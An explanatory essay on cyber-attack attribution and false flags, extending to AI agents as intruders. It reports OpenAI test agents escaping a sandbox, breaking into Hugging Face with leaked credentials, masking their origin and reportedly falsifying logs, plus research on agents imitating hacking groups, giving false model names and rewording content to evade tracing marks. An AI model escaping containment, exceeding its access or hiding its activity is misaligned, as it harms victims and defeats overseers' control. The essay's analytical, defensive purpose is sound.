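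Evidence from outside the victim's network is the hardest for an intruder to control. *All-source intelligence* combines technical evidence with intercepts, human sources and imagery. After the Moonlight Maze intrusions into American government networks, discovered in 1998, investigators checked old overhead images of suspected buildings for new communications equipment. They eventually attributed the intrusions to Russia.

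### Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, shortly before the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware shut down display monitors and Wi-Fi and took the Games' website offline, so visitors could not print their tickets. It also disabled the gates and lifts at a nearby ski resort. Researchers called the malware Olympic Destroyer, and within days they found clues in it pointing to China, Russia and North Korea.

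The Israeli company Intezer found links to China. It calculated that the malware shared 18.5 percent of its code with a password-stealing tool used by the Chinese group APT3. Talos, Cisco's security research arm, pointed out that APT3's tool came from Mimikatz, a free program that anyone could have adapted. Intezer also found a function for generating encryption keys that it had previously seen only in malware from APT10, another Chinese group. Talos could not rule out that this function was a genuine clue the attackers had left by mistake.

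Other clues pointed to Russia. The malware spread between computers much as NotPetya had in 2017, and it contained unused fragments connected with EternalBlue. The fragments may have been planted to mislead analysts or left over from an abandoned feature. Microsoft said the malware used a related method of attack, but withdrew the claim a couple of days later.

The clues pointing to North Korea looked strongest. One file name resembled those from the 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank, which investigators had linked to Lazarus, a North Korean group. The malware also erased large files in the same unusual way as a Lazarus program. Then Moscow-based Kaspersky examined the metadata that development software leaves in a finished program. This metadata matched Lazarus malware perfectly and matched no other file known to the company.

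Kaspersky's researchers found that the metadata didn't match the program. It listed old development software, but the program contained code that only a much newer version produces. Someone had copied the metadata from Lazarus, according to Kaspersky's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*. The researchers also found a version of the program without the forged metadata, which seemed to date from shortly after the attack on the ski resort's hotels. They suspected that its makers had been in a hurry and forgotten to add it.

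Kaspersky's accounts of its first reaction differ. According to *The Olympic False Flag*, the match led researchers to tentatively blame Lazarus at first, but in a technical article the company recalls that the match seemed "too good to be true". There were other reasons to doubt that Lazarus was responsible, since Kim Jong-un's sister attended the opening ceremony and Lazarus normally protected its malware more carefully.

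The clues also undermined one another, because a single attacker was unlikely to be Chinese, Russian and North Korean. Five days after the attack, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) suggested that the mix of clues might be a false flag. Later that month, Talos concluded that the malware alone did not identify the attacker.

Exposing the forgery removed one piece of evidence against North Korea but didn't reveal the attacker. Kaspersky traced a server in Argentina to a reseller in Bulgaria and a buyer who had used a privacy service in Norway. A related email address led to a network in Kazakhstan, where the trail ended. Fancy Bear had used some of the same commercial services, but anyone could buy them, and Kaspersky wondered whether somebody was framing Fancy Bear too.

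The Washington Post had meanwhile reported, citing two anonymous American officials, that Russian military spies were responsible. Kaspersky objected that such articles contained nothing anyone could verify and only spread rumours. That was a fair objection, though the officials were probably right.

Phishing emails helped connect the attack to Russia. Someone had been sending them to Olympic organisations since December 2017, and Kaspersky found that a hidden script in one closely resembled a script from the network of an Olympic Destroyer victim. Adamov and Carlsson say the attackers were eventually identified because they made mistakes, including reusing infrastructure. An American grand jury charged six Russian officers on 15 October 2020, according to the US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020).

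The US Department of Justice's indictment accuses two officers of writing parts of the malware and a third, Sergey Detistov, of preparing the infrastructure for a phishing campaign against the Games. It identifies all three as members of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Researchers call this unit Sandworm. Britain publicly blamed the GRU in the same month as the indictment. The charges came 32 months after the attack, and no court has tested the evidence because the accused are in Russia.

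There is no sign that anyone retaliated against North Korea or China. South Korea's president met Kim Jong-un for a summit in April 2018, less than three months after the attack. The attackers may not have expected retaliation. Kaspersky noted that they had enough access to do far more damage and that the malware did not erase itself, as if its makers wanted researchers to find it. One of its theories was that the attackers were testing how researchers would react to false evidence.

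### An Islamic State persona and borrowed Iranian tools

In April 2015 hackers knocked the French television channel TV5Monde off the air and destroyed some of its equipment. A group calling itself the Cyber Caliphate claimed responsibility and presented itself as part of Islamic State. The claim fit French fears, since Islamist gunmen had attacked the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in January. Making it required only an online identity and a statement.

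French investigators soon suspected Fancy Bear, according to The Cipher Brief, and the press had reported this suspicion by June. France did not formally blame the GRU until April 2025. Researchers have disagreed about which part of the GRU was involved, and DomainTools' *Centreon to Exim and Back* links the attack to Sandworm.

Tim Maurer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, distinguishes between inventing an online identity and posing as someone who exists. Only the second can redirect retaliation, because an invented hacker gives the victim no real target. The Cyber Caliphate combined the two, since the persona was fake but Islamic State was real. France was already bombing Islamic State in Iraq, so it is impossible to identify any separate retaliation for the attack on TV5Monde.

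In October 2019 British and American agencies revealed a more elaborate case. The Russian group Turla had used Iranian hackers' tools and access to attack 35 countries and had broken into systems in at least 20 of them, according to Coda Story, a news site. Most of the victims were in the Middle East. An investigator relying on infrastructure as evidence could have correctly traced an intrusion to Iranian hackers' servers and still have blamed the wrong country.

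Coda Story calls this a false flag, but it is unproven that Turla meant to frame Iran. Taking over another group's access is also an easy way to reach its victims, and the wrong blame may have been a side benefit. In June 2019 the security company Symantec publicly described Turla taking over an Iranian group's infrastructure in an attack from January 2018. Some victims may therefore have suspected Iran for well over a year.

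No government has publicly retaliated against Iran over these intrusions, but retaliation was a real risk. In June 2019 President Trump approved air strikes on Iran for shooting down an American drone, then called them off. Alexander Klimburg of The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies thought the British and American agencies had given up a lot by revealing what they could see. He thought they mainly wanted to discourage further false flags, and he was particularly worried about fake cyber terrorism.

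### Covers that wore thin quickly

NotPetya spread from Ukraine in June 2017 and caused billions of dollars in damage worldwide. It posed as ransomware, which was a cover story rather than a false flag because it did not point to any particular gang. Ukraine blamed Russia within days. Britain and the United States formally did so in February 2018, and the United States charged named officers more than three years after the attack.

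On 13 January 2022, six weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers defaced Ukrainian government websites and attacked government computers with destructive malware called WhisperGate. They posed as Poles and left messages in Ukrainian, Russian and Polish. Ukraine accused Russia within days, and Britain blamed Russian military intelligence in May.

Identifying the Russian unit responsible took much longer. The security company ESET attributed WhisperGate to Sandworm, as Adamov and Carlsson had done in earlier work. In September 2024 American prosecutors instead charged members of another GRU unit, 29155, better known for sabotage and assassination.

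Adamov and Carlsson then tested whether software would have identified the right unit. They trained eight standard classifiers on the indicators and techniques of ten hacking groups. Five chose Sandworm, three of them with scores of about 90 percent or more. ChatGPT, using the older model GPT-4o, rated Sandworm 80 percent likely and four other suspects between 55 and 70 percent each. These five figures add up to 330 percent, so they cannot be probabilities for a single culprit. The researchers report that the model did better with additional intelligence, but this may have contained much of the answer. Confusing two units of the GRU would at least not have led to retaliation against the wrong country.

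| Attack | False suspect or cover | First public sign of the true attacker | Official attribution by a Western government | Retaliation against the false suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV5Monde, April 2015 | Islamic State | About two months | Ten years, by France | No separate act identifiable |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Ordinary extortionists | Days | Just under eight months | None known |
| Turla's use of Iranian access, from January 2018 or earlier | Iranian hackers; intent unproven | About 17 months | About 21 months | None known |
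| Olympic Destroyer, February 2018 | North Korea, with clues to China | About two weeks, from anonymous officials | 32 months | None known |
| WhisperGate, January 2022 | Polish hackers | Days | About four months | None known |

Governments often wait to publish what they already believe, so the dates of official accusations make the deceptions seem to have lasted longer than they did. France suspected Russia for almost ten years before formally accusing it. The lack of retaliation against the framed parties is also weak evidence that the false trails failed. None of these governments used force against Russia over the attacks, so they might have done little to a framed party even if they had believed the false evidence.

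### Why the false trails failed, and how much that proves

The false trails mostly failed because they contradicted other evidence. Olympic Destroyer's metadata didn't match its code, and an attack on the Olympics made little sense for North Korea, whose leader had sent his sister there. A deceiver has to control many kinds of evidence at once, including some in other people's records, and investigators may need only one contradiction to detect the deception. Rid and Buchanan similarly conclude that in ordinary attacks, defenders have to prevent every intrusion, but a single mistake by an intruder may give investigators the clue they need.

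They add that attackers reliably make mistakes. But almost all their examples come from published company reports, which companies write when they have found something. Those reports would leave out attackers who made no mistakes and, as The Cipher Brief observes, successful false flags.

Robert Dannenberg, a former CIA officer, told The Cipher Brief that false flags generally don't fool intelligence services for very long, but he could judge only the ones that somebody had exposed. Egloff argues in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that states have become better at attribution and that much of the significant activity now has a named culprit. As with the terrorist attacks Lieber and Press studied, though, the named culprit could be the wrong one.

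Few governments can check an accusation for themselves. The NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, can often attribute attacks with confidence but cannot publish their evidence, according to a Kaspersky paper quoted by The Cipher Brief. The paper describes them as having "the gift to attribute without being believed". Other countries have to decide whether to trust them. Smaller states may have neither the secret sources nor enough skilled analysts to test an accusation before they act on it.

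James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, finds surprisingly few known false flags in cyberspace and traces many of them to Russia. That may be because Russian agencies use the tactic most, or because Western governments and companies, which make most of the public accusations, have less reason to expose their own side. In 2017 WikiLeaks alleged that a CIA unit called Umbrage collected other hackers' techniques to imitate them. The Cipher Brief thinks the CIA more likely wanted to save time, but outsiders have no good way to settle the question.

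A false trail can also be useful without convincing any investigator. Cisco Talos warned that a guilty country could cite researchers' mistaken attributions when it denies an attack. If the public cannot tell which experts to believe, an elected government will find it harder to justify a response. Olympic Destroyer may have given the GRU some of this protection. An attacker who wants two other parties to fight needs much more than public doubt, because the victim has to be sure enough of the wrong culprit to retaliate.

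But that certainty has to last only until the retaliatory strike, and Rid and Buchanan warn that political events can move faster than an investigation, even one by the best teams. Reuters' *Olympics hack highlights emerging 'false flags' threat* (2018) reported that Kaspersky presented its evidence of the forged metadata on 8 March 2018. That was 27 days after the attack, and the South Korean government had been under no pressure to retaliate in the meantime.

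## Does attribution still work when the intruder is an AI agent?

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. When the company disclosed the intrusion, it did not know whose agents they were.

An *AI agent* is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. Its *harness* is the software that gives the model tools and runs its actions. Somebody still has to start the agent, but it then chooses most of the commands itself. Investigators therefore lose some of the clues that human intruders leave, such as the lunch breaks of the Chinese officers whom the United States charged in 2014. Models and harnesses also behave in characteristic ways, but thousands of people may be using the same model and harness.

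### The Hugging Face intrusion

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could find and exploit security flaws. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI had disabled some safeguards for the test and confined the agents to a sandbox, an environment meant to keep them off the internet. From 8 July, agents got out by exploiting a flaw in Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to their test and searched for them there. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of the processes that handle datasets on Hugging Face's production systems and had downloaded four private code repositories.

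Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and disclosed it on 16 July. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that Hugging Face could see what the intruder had done, but had no standard way to tell from the traffic that OpenAI was the company responsible.

Some of the evidence could have misled investigators. One agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents, so tracing the accounts involved might have led to people who had nothing to do with the attack. Another agent got a public screenshot service to fetch data for it, so the logs would have shown that service's address instead of OpenAI's. The agents were trying to gain access and do not seem to have meant to frame anyone. The same may have been true of Turla when it used Iranian hackers' servers.

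OpenAI had the missing half of the evidence but was slow to recognise it. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test and decided the test could continue. On 5 July they discovered that agents had taken control of Artifactory and took it offline. The tests resumed two days later.

OpenAI next detected suspicious activity on 19 July. It asked Hugging Face to replace some credentials it had found while investigating, kept investigating, and concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably behind the intrusion. It told Hugging Face the same day. The two companies connected their investigations only then, a week after the attack had ended.

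Different accounts attach different dates to the incident, but the dates fit together because they refer to different events.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents in the hacking test begin reaching the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own network |
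| 20 July | OpenAI links that activity to Hugging Face and tells the company |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts that its models were responsible |

OpenAI's report also describes an agent getting past the network controls on the night of 9 July, in what seems to have been a separate escape. Other agents had used exposed Hugging Face credentials on 26 May, but OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion.

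The attribution is about as secure as one can be, because OpenAI had records of what its agents did, admitted responsibility, and hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings. But it relies on that admission, and a hostile operator with the same records would have kept quiet, so the case is poor evidence that a victim on its own can trace an AI agent. Even with OpenAI's cooperation, the answer came four days after Hugging Face's disclosure. Retaliation can come sooner than that, as when Israel invaded Lebanon within three days of the Argov shooting.

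### One model in five disguises

Without a confession, investigators might try to recognise the intruder by its habitual methods, or TTPs. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents fundamentally undermine this kind of attribution. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the security industry's term for a skilled hacking group that usually works for a state.

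The researchers gave one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, written profiles of five hacking groups. Three were Russian: Fancy Bear, Sandworm and Cozy Bear, which belongs to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The others were China's APT41 and North Korea's Lazarus. The profiles came from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques and the groups known to use them.

Under each profile, agents attacked each of two practice networks twice, once against each of two AI defenders, for a total of 20 runs. The defenders had a 30-minute head start, and each run lasted about six hours. One network imitated a technology company, and agents took full control of 2 to 12 of its machines in every run. The other imitated a hospital and a government agency, with stricter barriers between its parts, and the agents made almost no progress.

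On the company network, 55 to 80 percent of the techniques the agents used appeared in the catalogue's entry for the group they were imitating. The match was closest for Cozy Bear (33 of 41 techniques) and weakest for Lazarus (21 of 38). Each count combines the two runs imitating that group. The paper concludes that an analyst could plausibly mistake the agents for the real groups.

An analyst needs to know whether an attack looks more like Lazarus than like any other group. The percentages don't show this, because Balassone and colleagues report no scores against the other four profiles. Their appendix lists more than a dozen techniques under all five groups, including logging in with valid accounts, running commands in PowerShell and copying a network's password database. An agent that used these techniques while posing as Lazarus matched Fancy Bear just as well.

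The paper considers some behaviour specific to one profile. For Fancy Bear, this was logging in with a stolen password hash, a scrambled form of the password that some systems accept in its place. But the paper's results list the same technique under the APT41, Sandworm and Lazarus profiles. The experiment also had no runs without a profile, so nobody can say how much of the match came from imitation rather than ordinary hacking.

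The researchers stress that the agents opened every attack, without exception, by scanning the network, looking for services and guessing passwords. But their list of techniques for one Cozy Bear run has no entry for active scanning. A bigger problem is that every agent on a given network received the same instructions and started from the same place. Human hackers would probably have begun by scanning too, but none took part for comparison.

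The paper also draws two conclusions that are hard to reconcile. One is that the imitation is good enough to fool analysts, in which case the victim may blame the group being imitated. The other is that the agents' traces "bear little resemblance to their assigned profiles", because they used at most 34 percent of the relevant techniques listed for their group, and that all AI intruders look alike. In that case the victim has no particular country to strike.

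One habit the agents shared might reveal an imitation. In eight of the ten runs on the company network, agents took over Velociraptor, the defenders' monitoring tool, and used it to send commands, a tactic that none of the profiles mentions. An analyst who saw this might suspect an AI agent, although the tool still had its default passwords, which would have tempted a human intruder too.

The agents also produced little of the evidence that analysts rely on in real cases. They did not write custom malware, trick employees with phishing emails or try to destroy their traces. They had no servers with years of rental records, no earlier victims and no political motive. The experiment therefore could not test for the kind of contradiction that exposed the forgery in Olympic Destroyer.

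The model itself wrote up each run and matched its actions to the catalogue, and a person then checked the result. Nobody gave the logs to a human analyst and asked who was responsible. The researchers repeated two of the five imitations with a different harness and got similar percentages. They call that harness independently developed, but two of the paper's authors developed it.

Seven of the eleven authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agents' software and supplies one of the defending models to governments. Another works for the company that provided the practice networks. The paper declares no competing interests. Companies that sell AI security tools benefit if customers think the old methods have stopped working, which is a reason to want independent replication.

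"Collapse" is therefore too strong, but TTPs have probably become weaker evidence. How far a clue should move an analyst depends on how much more often it would appear if the suspect were guilty:

odds after the clue = odds before × (chance of the clue if the suspect did it ÷ chance of the clue if someone else did).

Suppose a set of habits appears in 80 percent of a group's attacks and 2 percent of everyone else's. Finding those habits in an attack multiplies the odds that the group is responsible by 40. If easier imitation raised the second figure to 20 percent, finding them would multiply the odds by only 4. An analyst who began with even odds would then be 80 percent sure instead of 98 percent. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how often attackers imitate one another. Imitation was possible before AI agents, and MITRE publishes plans for mimicking known groups in security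 exercises. But it used to take skilled people a lot of work.

Language has become a weaker clue for the same reason. In November 2026 Google reported an automated attack tool with Russian-language comments in its code. The comments make it slightly more likely that a Russian speaker worked on the tool. But a language model could fake such comments with far fewer mistakes than the North Korean hackers whose Russian comments did not fool native speakers. A model might also have written them in Russian because it was adapting someone else's Russian code. Even a real Russian speaker could be a criminal with no connection to the Russian state, or could live outside Russia.

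### Recognising the model and its harness

If an agent's methods don't reveal which group is behind it, its small habits may still reveal what software it runs on. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that offer an agent something valuable, such as access keys, and require it to complete a few ordinary-looking tasks to get it. The title refers to a biblical story in which people revealed their origin by how they pronounced a word.

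One decoy requires the visitor to state which model it is running, as if this were a normal part of connecting. The decoy then prompts the visitor for short pieces of writing, such as an entry in an operator's log, before releasing the keys. Each model has a recognisable pattern in how often it uses short strings of characters, so the researchers count strings of two to five characters in the text and compare the result with samples from known models.

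On the two decoys that collected both names and writing, the method identified the right model among 15 in 90 to 92 percent of attacks. Most of this success came from agents that gave their names. Across three decoys, names alone identified the model in 84 to 90 percent of attacks, and writing alone in 36 to 54 percent. Random guessing would be right about 7 percent of the time.

In 32 percent of the attacks, agents also gave false names without anyone telling them to, usually the name of an old model that is no longer in service. Thirteen of the 15 models gave the name of the same old version of Anthropic's Claude at least once. In one attack, Grok 4.6 connected under 69 different names. To deal with this, the researchers ignore names that models often borrow and accept the first plausible one that remains. An investigator who didn't know that models do this might complain to the wrong company,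 even though nobody had intended to deceive.

In 92 percent of attacks, the researchers also identified which of four harnesses the agent was using. Some harnesses hide part of any password in a file before the model reads it, so defenders can plant several passwords in a decoy and check which ones come back intact. Harnesses also differ in how long they wait for a slow reply and in whether they send several requests at once. One of the four harnesses ran with only a single model, so that part of the test could not fully separate the harness's behavior from the model's.

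The method still partly worked when Pasquini and colleagues told six models to give a particular false name, which the models did in 92 percent of attacks. The share of models that the researchers could identify by name fell from 95 to 8 percent, but identification by writing fell only from 81 to 77 percent. Both figures for writing are higher than in the main test, perhaps because the program already had samples of these models doing the same task.

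The experiment tested hiding, though, not framing. The false names all belonged to models outside the group of 15. The researchers suggest trusting a name only if they have samples of that model's writing, and otherwise relying on the writing. This raised overall accuracy under concealment from 8 to 79 percent. But under this rule, an agent that claimed to be one of the 15 known models would be believed. Comparing the name with the writing might expose the lie, but the experiment did not test this or include agents that tried to copy another model's style.

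Even a perfect result would identify only the software. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, a security research team, found that an attacker was using the Chinese model DeepSeek with a harness called Hermes Agent, because the attacker had accidentally exposed session logs and configuration files. Anyone can download both, so a Chinese model is weak evidence of a Chinese attacker, much as traffic through the Emirates was weak evidence against Iraq in 1998. But people who hear "Chinese AI attacked us" may assume that the attacker was Chinese too.

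If investigators recognise that an attacker used a model that only one company offers, they know which company to ask about its customers. A recurring combination of model and harness might also connect attacks that would otherwise look unrelated.

*Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) addresses a version of that second problem in which AI agents are the victims. An attacker sends hidden instructions to several agents in one organisation, and each agent's defences have access to only a fragment of the campaign. The researchers' program compares the wording of the messages and the sequence of tools the agents use afterwards. In a simulated test, given one pair of incidents from the same campaign and one unrelated pair, it would rank the same-campaign pair higher about 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

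Linking attacks in this way doesn't tell investigators who is behind them. It can strengthen a case if one attack in the series left a clear trail. If investigators have blamed the wrong party for one attack, it can also spread the mistake to all the others.

### Searching the provider's logs

Investigators need help from the company that runs the model to trace the software to a customer. Most people who use a powerful model send their requests over the internet to this provider, which records them under an account. The victim can't see that account, and the provider may not know that an attack is taking place. Chocron and colleagues propose a way to connect the attack to the account. OpenAI and Hugging Face had no such method in July.

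An authorised investigator places distinctive content where the agent will read it, for example an unusual reference code in a customer-service message. The agent passes the content to its model, so the code enters the model provider's logs. The investigator notes the time and asks providers to search their logs for the code over a short period around then. A match leads to a session and the account that paid for it.

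Exact codes work almost perfectly if nobody is trying to avoid them. An attacker who expects them can try to remove them by putting a program between the agent and the outside world that rewords everything the agent reads. To counter this, the researchers mark the content with a combination of ordinary features that the agent needs to understand to do its job, such as a caller's mood or the purpose of a web page. The provider then uses a trained classifier to look for sessions that contain enough of those features.

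| Type of content | Marked sessions found | After general rewording | After rewriting aimed at the marks | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

These results come from tests with five marks, where the provider had to find at least three or four of them. Aggressive rewriting can defeat the method in conversations. In separate hacking exercises with six marks, however, it also removed information that agents needed, which cut the share of challenges they solved from 39 to 17 percent.

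The wrong matches are a more serious problem for attribution. If a provider had 10,000 sessions running at the time, an error rate of 3.6 percent would produce about 360 innocent matches as well as the guilty one. Stricter settings reduce that number but miss more attackers. For conversations, one stricter setting wrongly matched only 0.2 percent of unmarked sessions and still found 79 percent of the marked ones, which would leave about 20 innocent matches in 10,000. Chocron and colleagues treat the output as a list for people to review, and warn providers to choose settings that suit the consequences of a mistake. Such a list could be a good start to an investigation, but it would be reckless to launch a military strike based on it.

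The investigator also has to act while the agent is still reading new material. Hugging Face would have needed to place its marks during the intrusion or shortly before it, and the logs OpenAI searched would have needed to include its test sessions. If both conditions had been met, OpenAI might have learned days earlier what its agents were doing.

A correct match identifies an account, which may not belong to the attacker. The agents in July used credentials that other people had exposed, and attackers can also steal accounts with AI providers. A provider's log could then be convincing evidence against an innocent customer. The researchers also assume that the provider answers honestly. OpenAI did, even though the answer embarrassed it. A provider in a hostile country might refuse to search or protect its own government, and foreign investigators would have little chance of checking its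 answer.

The method cannot work if attackers download a model and run it on their own computers, because they then have no account with a provider and leave no logs there. Chocron and colleagues exclude this case from their proposal. They argue that even malicious users depend on hosted models because these are the most capable and the easiest to use, and they cite a suspected Chinese state group that used Anthropic's Claude Code against roughly thirty targets. But that operation is public because Anthropic discovered and reported it. No provider could have made the same discovery about attackers who ran their own models, so such examples cannot show how common those attackers are.

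A state that wanted another country to take the blame would have good reasons to run its own model and the money to do it, though it might have to accept a less capable one. If it did, investigators would have to rely on traces in the victim's network and whatever they could learn from outside it.

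## What can intelligence and contact between governments add to forensic evidence?

Intelligence agencies can study the suspects as well as the traces an attack left behind, so a false flag that fools forensic analysts may still fail. If an attacker copies Iranian malware perfectly, a rival government listening to the Iranian officials who would have had to order the attack will still hear no orders or requests for progress reports. It may even hear them asking one another what happened.

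Nobody had framed Iran for Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, but many people suspected that Iran had ordered it, because it had armed and funded Hamas for years. Within days, American officials told reporters they had intelligence that the attack had surprised senior Iranian leaders. Their surprise did not excuse their support for Hamas, but it weakened the case that they had planned the attack. Captured weapons could not have provided that evidence.

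Silence is weak evidence of innocence unless the agency would probably have overheard a guilty suspect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agency thinks a suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and that it would have overheard a guilty suspect's planning 70 percent of the time. If it hears nothing, the probability of guilt falls to 23 percent. If it would have overheard the planning only 10 percent of the time, the probability falls only to 47 percent. An agency therefore needs to know how good its own coverage is.

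Even if an attack surprises a government's leaders, another part of that government may have carried it out. Israel's prime minister did not know about the Lavon operation, and the officers who staged the Mukden incident had not told the government in Tokyo.

### Libyan messages about a Berlin discotheque

Early on 5 April 1986 a bomb exploded in La Belle, a West Berlin discotheque popular with American soldiers. It killed two soldiers and a Turkish woman and injured more than 200 people. Libya was an obvious suspect, because its forces had clashed with the US Navy in the Gulf of Sidra less than two weeks earlier.

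On 14 April President Reagan announced air strikes on Libya and described the intelligence against it in unusual detail. He said that on 25 March Tripoli had ordered its embassy in East Berlin to carry out an indiscriminate attack on Americans. On 4 April the embassy replied that the attack would happen the next morning, and afterwards it reported a great success. Reagan called the evidence "direct", "precise" and "irrefutable".

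A bomb fragment cannot show who gave the order. Two of the messages also came before the explosion, so Libya could not have been taking credit for someone else's attack.

In 1986 outsiders could verify almost none of this. The White House published no transcripts. The Libyans learned from Reagan's summary alone that someone was reading their messages, and they reportedly changed their codes. Victor Ostrovsky, a former officer of the Israeli intelligence service Mossad, later claimed that Israel had hidden a transmitter in Tripoli and used it to broadcast fake Libyan orders for the Americans to intercept. Nobody has corroborated his story, but someone who knows what an agency is listening to may be able to feed it false messages.

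Better public evidence came from East Germany after reunification, when prosecutors obtained the files of its secret police, the Stasi. The Stasi had watched the Libyans in East Berlin and had an informer among the plotters. In November 2001 a Berlin court convicted four people, including a former employee of the Libyan embassy, and found that the Libyan secret service was behind the attack. The court could not establish that Muammar Gaddafi had personally ordered the bombing. The judge complained that the American and German governments had been reluctant to share their intelligence.

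The Stasi was on the Soviet side in the Cold War, and its files did not depend on American intercepts. So Reagan was very probably right about Libya, and Ostrovsky's story cannot explain away the case against it. But the air strikes came ten days after the bombing, and the public waited fifteen years for evidence that had been tested in court.

### American access to North Korean networks

On 24 November 2014, hackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace disabled thousands of computers at Sony Pictures. They then published the studio's emails and several unreleased films. Sony was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill Kim Jong-un.

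The FBI accused North Korea on 19 December. It cited code that resembled earlier North Korean malware, internet addresses linked to North Korea, and similarities to a 2013 attack on South Korean banks and broadcasters. An impostor might have copied much of this, and some security researchers thought a former Sony employee was a more likely culprit. In January the FBI's director, James Comey, added that the hackers had sometimes failed to hide their real addresses, which only North Korea used.

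Later that month The New York Times reported that the NSA had been getting into North Korean networks since 2010, with help from South Korea and other allies, and that evidence from this access had convinced President Obama that North Korea was responsible. If the report is right, outside experts had spent a month arguing over the weaker part of the evidence. The access had not prevented the attack, apparently because the early phishing emails had not looked important. An agency may not be able to tell that a message matters until it knows what happened next.

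Outsiders got much more evidence to examine in September 2018, when American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok. Their 179-page complaint drew on about 100 search warrants for email and social media accounts. It connected accounts used against Sony with others used in the theft from Bangladesh's central bank. Much of this evidence came from companies' records, so prosecutors could publish it without exposing the NSA's methods. Park has not stood trial. The complaint also came almost four years after the Sony attack, while the United States had imposed sanctions on North Korea within six weeks of it.

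In both cases the American government seems to have been right, and it acted long before outsiders could check its evidence. Allies may see more than the public does, but they often receive a summary instead of the original messages, so they too have to accept findings they can't fully check.

### Sources that lie and suspects nobody is watching

The United States damaged that trust before it invaded Iraq. Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi engineer codenamed "Curveball", sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. The Germans passed on about a hundred reports of his claims but did not let American intelligence officers question him before the war. Officers in both countries had doubts about him, but Colin Powell used his story in the UN speech at which he held up the vial. Nobody found the laboratories after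 the invasion, and in 2011 al-Janabi admitted to The Guardian that he had invented them because he wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein.

Powell said that several sources had reported the mobile laboratories. One of them was a defector whom American military intelligence had already declared a fabricator, but the warning did not reach the people writing the assessments, so they kept using his reports. Analysts expected Iraq to have biological weapons, so they took a few unreliable reports that agreed with one another as confirmation.

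A false witness could make a frame-up much more convincing, although Curveball's claims were not about who had carried out an attack. Planted malware can suggest that a country's hackers were involved, and a witness can add the motive and the name of the general who gave the order, which forensic evidence lacks.

Agencies also put most of their effort into watching old enemies, so they may be able to clear an enemy of an attack but have little information about the true attacker if it is a friend, a new group or a private company. Good coverage of a friend can help, too. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that, three months before the Nord Stream explosions, a European ally had warned the CIA of a Ukrainian plan to blow up the pipelines. That warning may help explain why Western governments did not formally accuse Russia.

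### What intelligence could see of an AI attacker

No AI system pursuing hostile aims of its own is known to have tried to frame a state, so how much an intelligence agency could see of such an attacker is a matter of inference. It would have no unhappy colleagues who might defect and no meetings to photograph. But it would need computers and money, and for some attacks, people.

A powerful model runs on expensive chips that use a lot of electricity. An operation with thousands of copies would have to rent those chips, steal time on them or use the model developer's own. The owner of the machines might notice an unexplained bill or load. A single copy of a smaller model is much harder to find because it can run on one server and look like ordinary business. Even a large operation may not arouse suspicion if, like the Hugging Face intrusion, it grows out of a test that the company approved.

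AI agents that work together have to exchange information, some of which may survive in files. Investigators who seized a machine containing the model and its notes might learn more than they would from a human prisoner, since they could run the model again under different conditions. But they would have to treat the notes with suspicion. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the nearly 700 agents that took part in the Hugging Face intrusion tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A company's records of what its AI did are good evidence only if the AI could not alter them.

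Payments leave records with banks and cryptocurrency exchanges, although the accounts may be stolen. An AI attacker that wanted something physical moved or built would probably have to hire someone. Helpers can become informants or be arrested.

But helpers may be wrong about whom they work for. Spies call this deception false-flag recruitment. In 2012 Foreign Policy reported, citing American intelligence memos, that Israeli officers had posed as CIA officers to recruit members of Jundallah, a militant group that attacked Iran. Israel denied it. If the report is true, a captured recruit could have honestly but wrongly told Iranian interrogators that he worked for the CIA. An AI that dealt with its helpers only by message would have even less need to look like whoever it claimed to be.

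Listening to the accused should still help when the attacker is an AI, because the officials of a framed government are still human and will not have planned the attack. But their surprise becomes weaker evidence of innocence once governments and companies run powerful agents of their own. Officials whose agents had attacked another country might be as slow to realise it as OpenAI was, and could sincerely deny an attack that their own agents had carried out.

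### Why nobody believes a denial

A government that meant to keep an attack secret will nearly always deny it, and so will an innocent one, so a denial hardly changes the odds that a government is guilty. A record of lying makes a denial even less convincing. In December 2002 Iraq, which had hidden its biological weapons programme until 1995, gave the UN a declaration of about 12,000 pages saying that it had no banned weapons left. That claim was true, but the American government took the gaps in the document as further proof of deceit.

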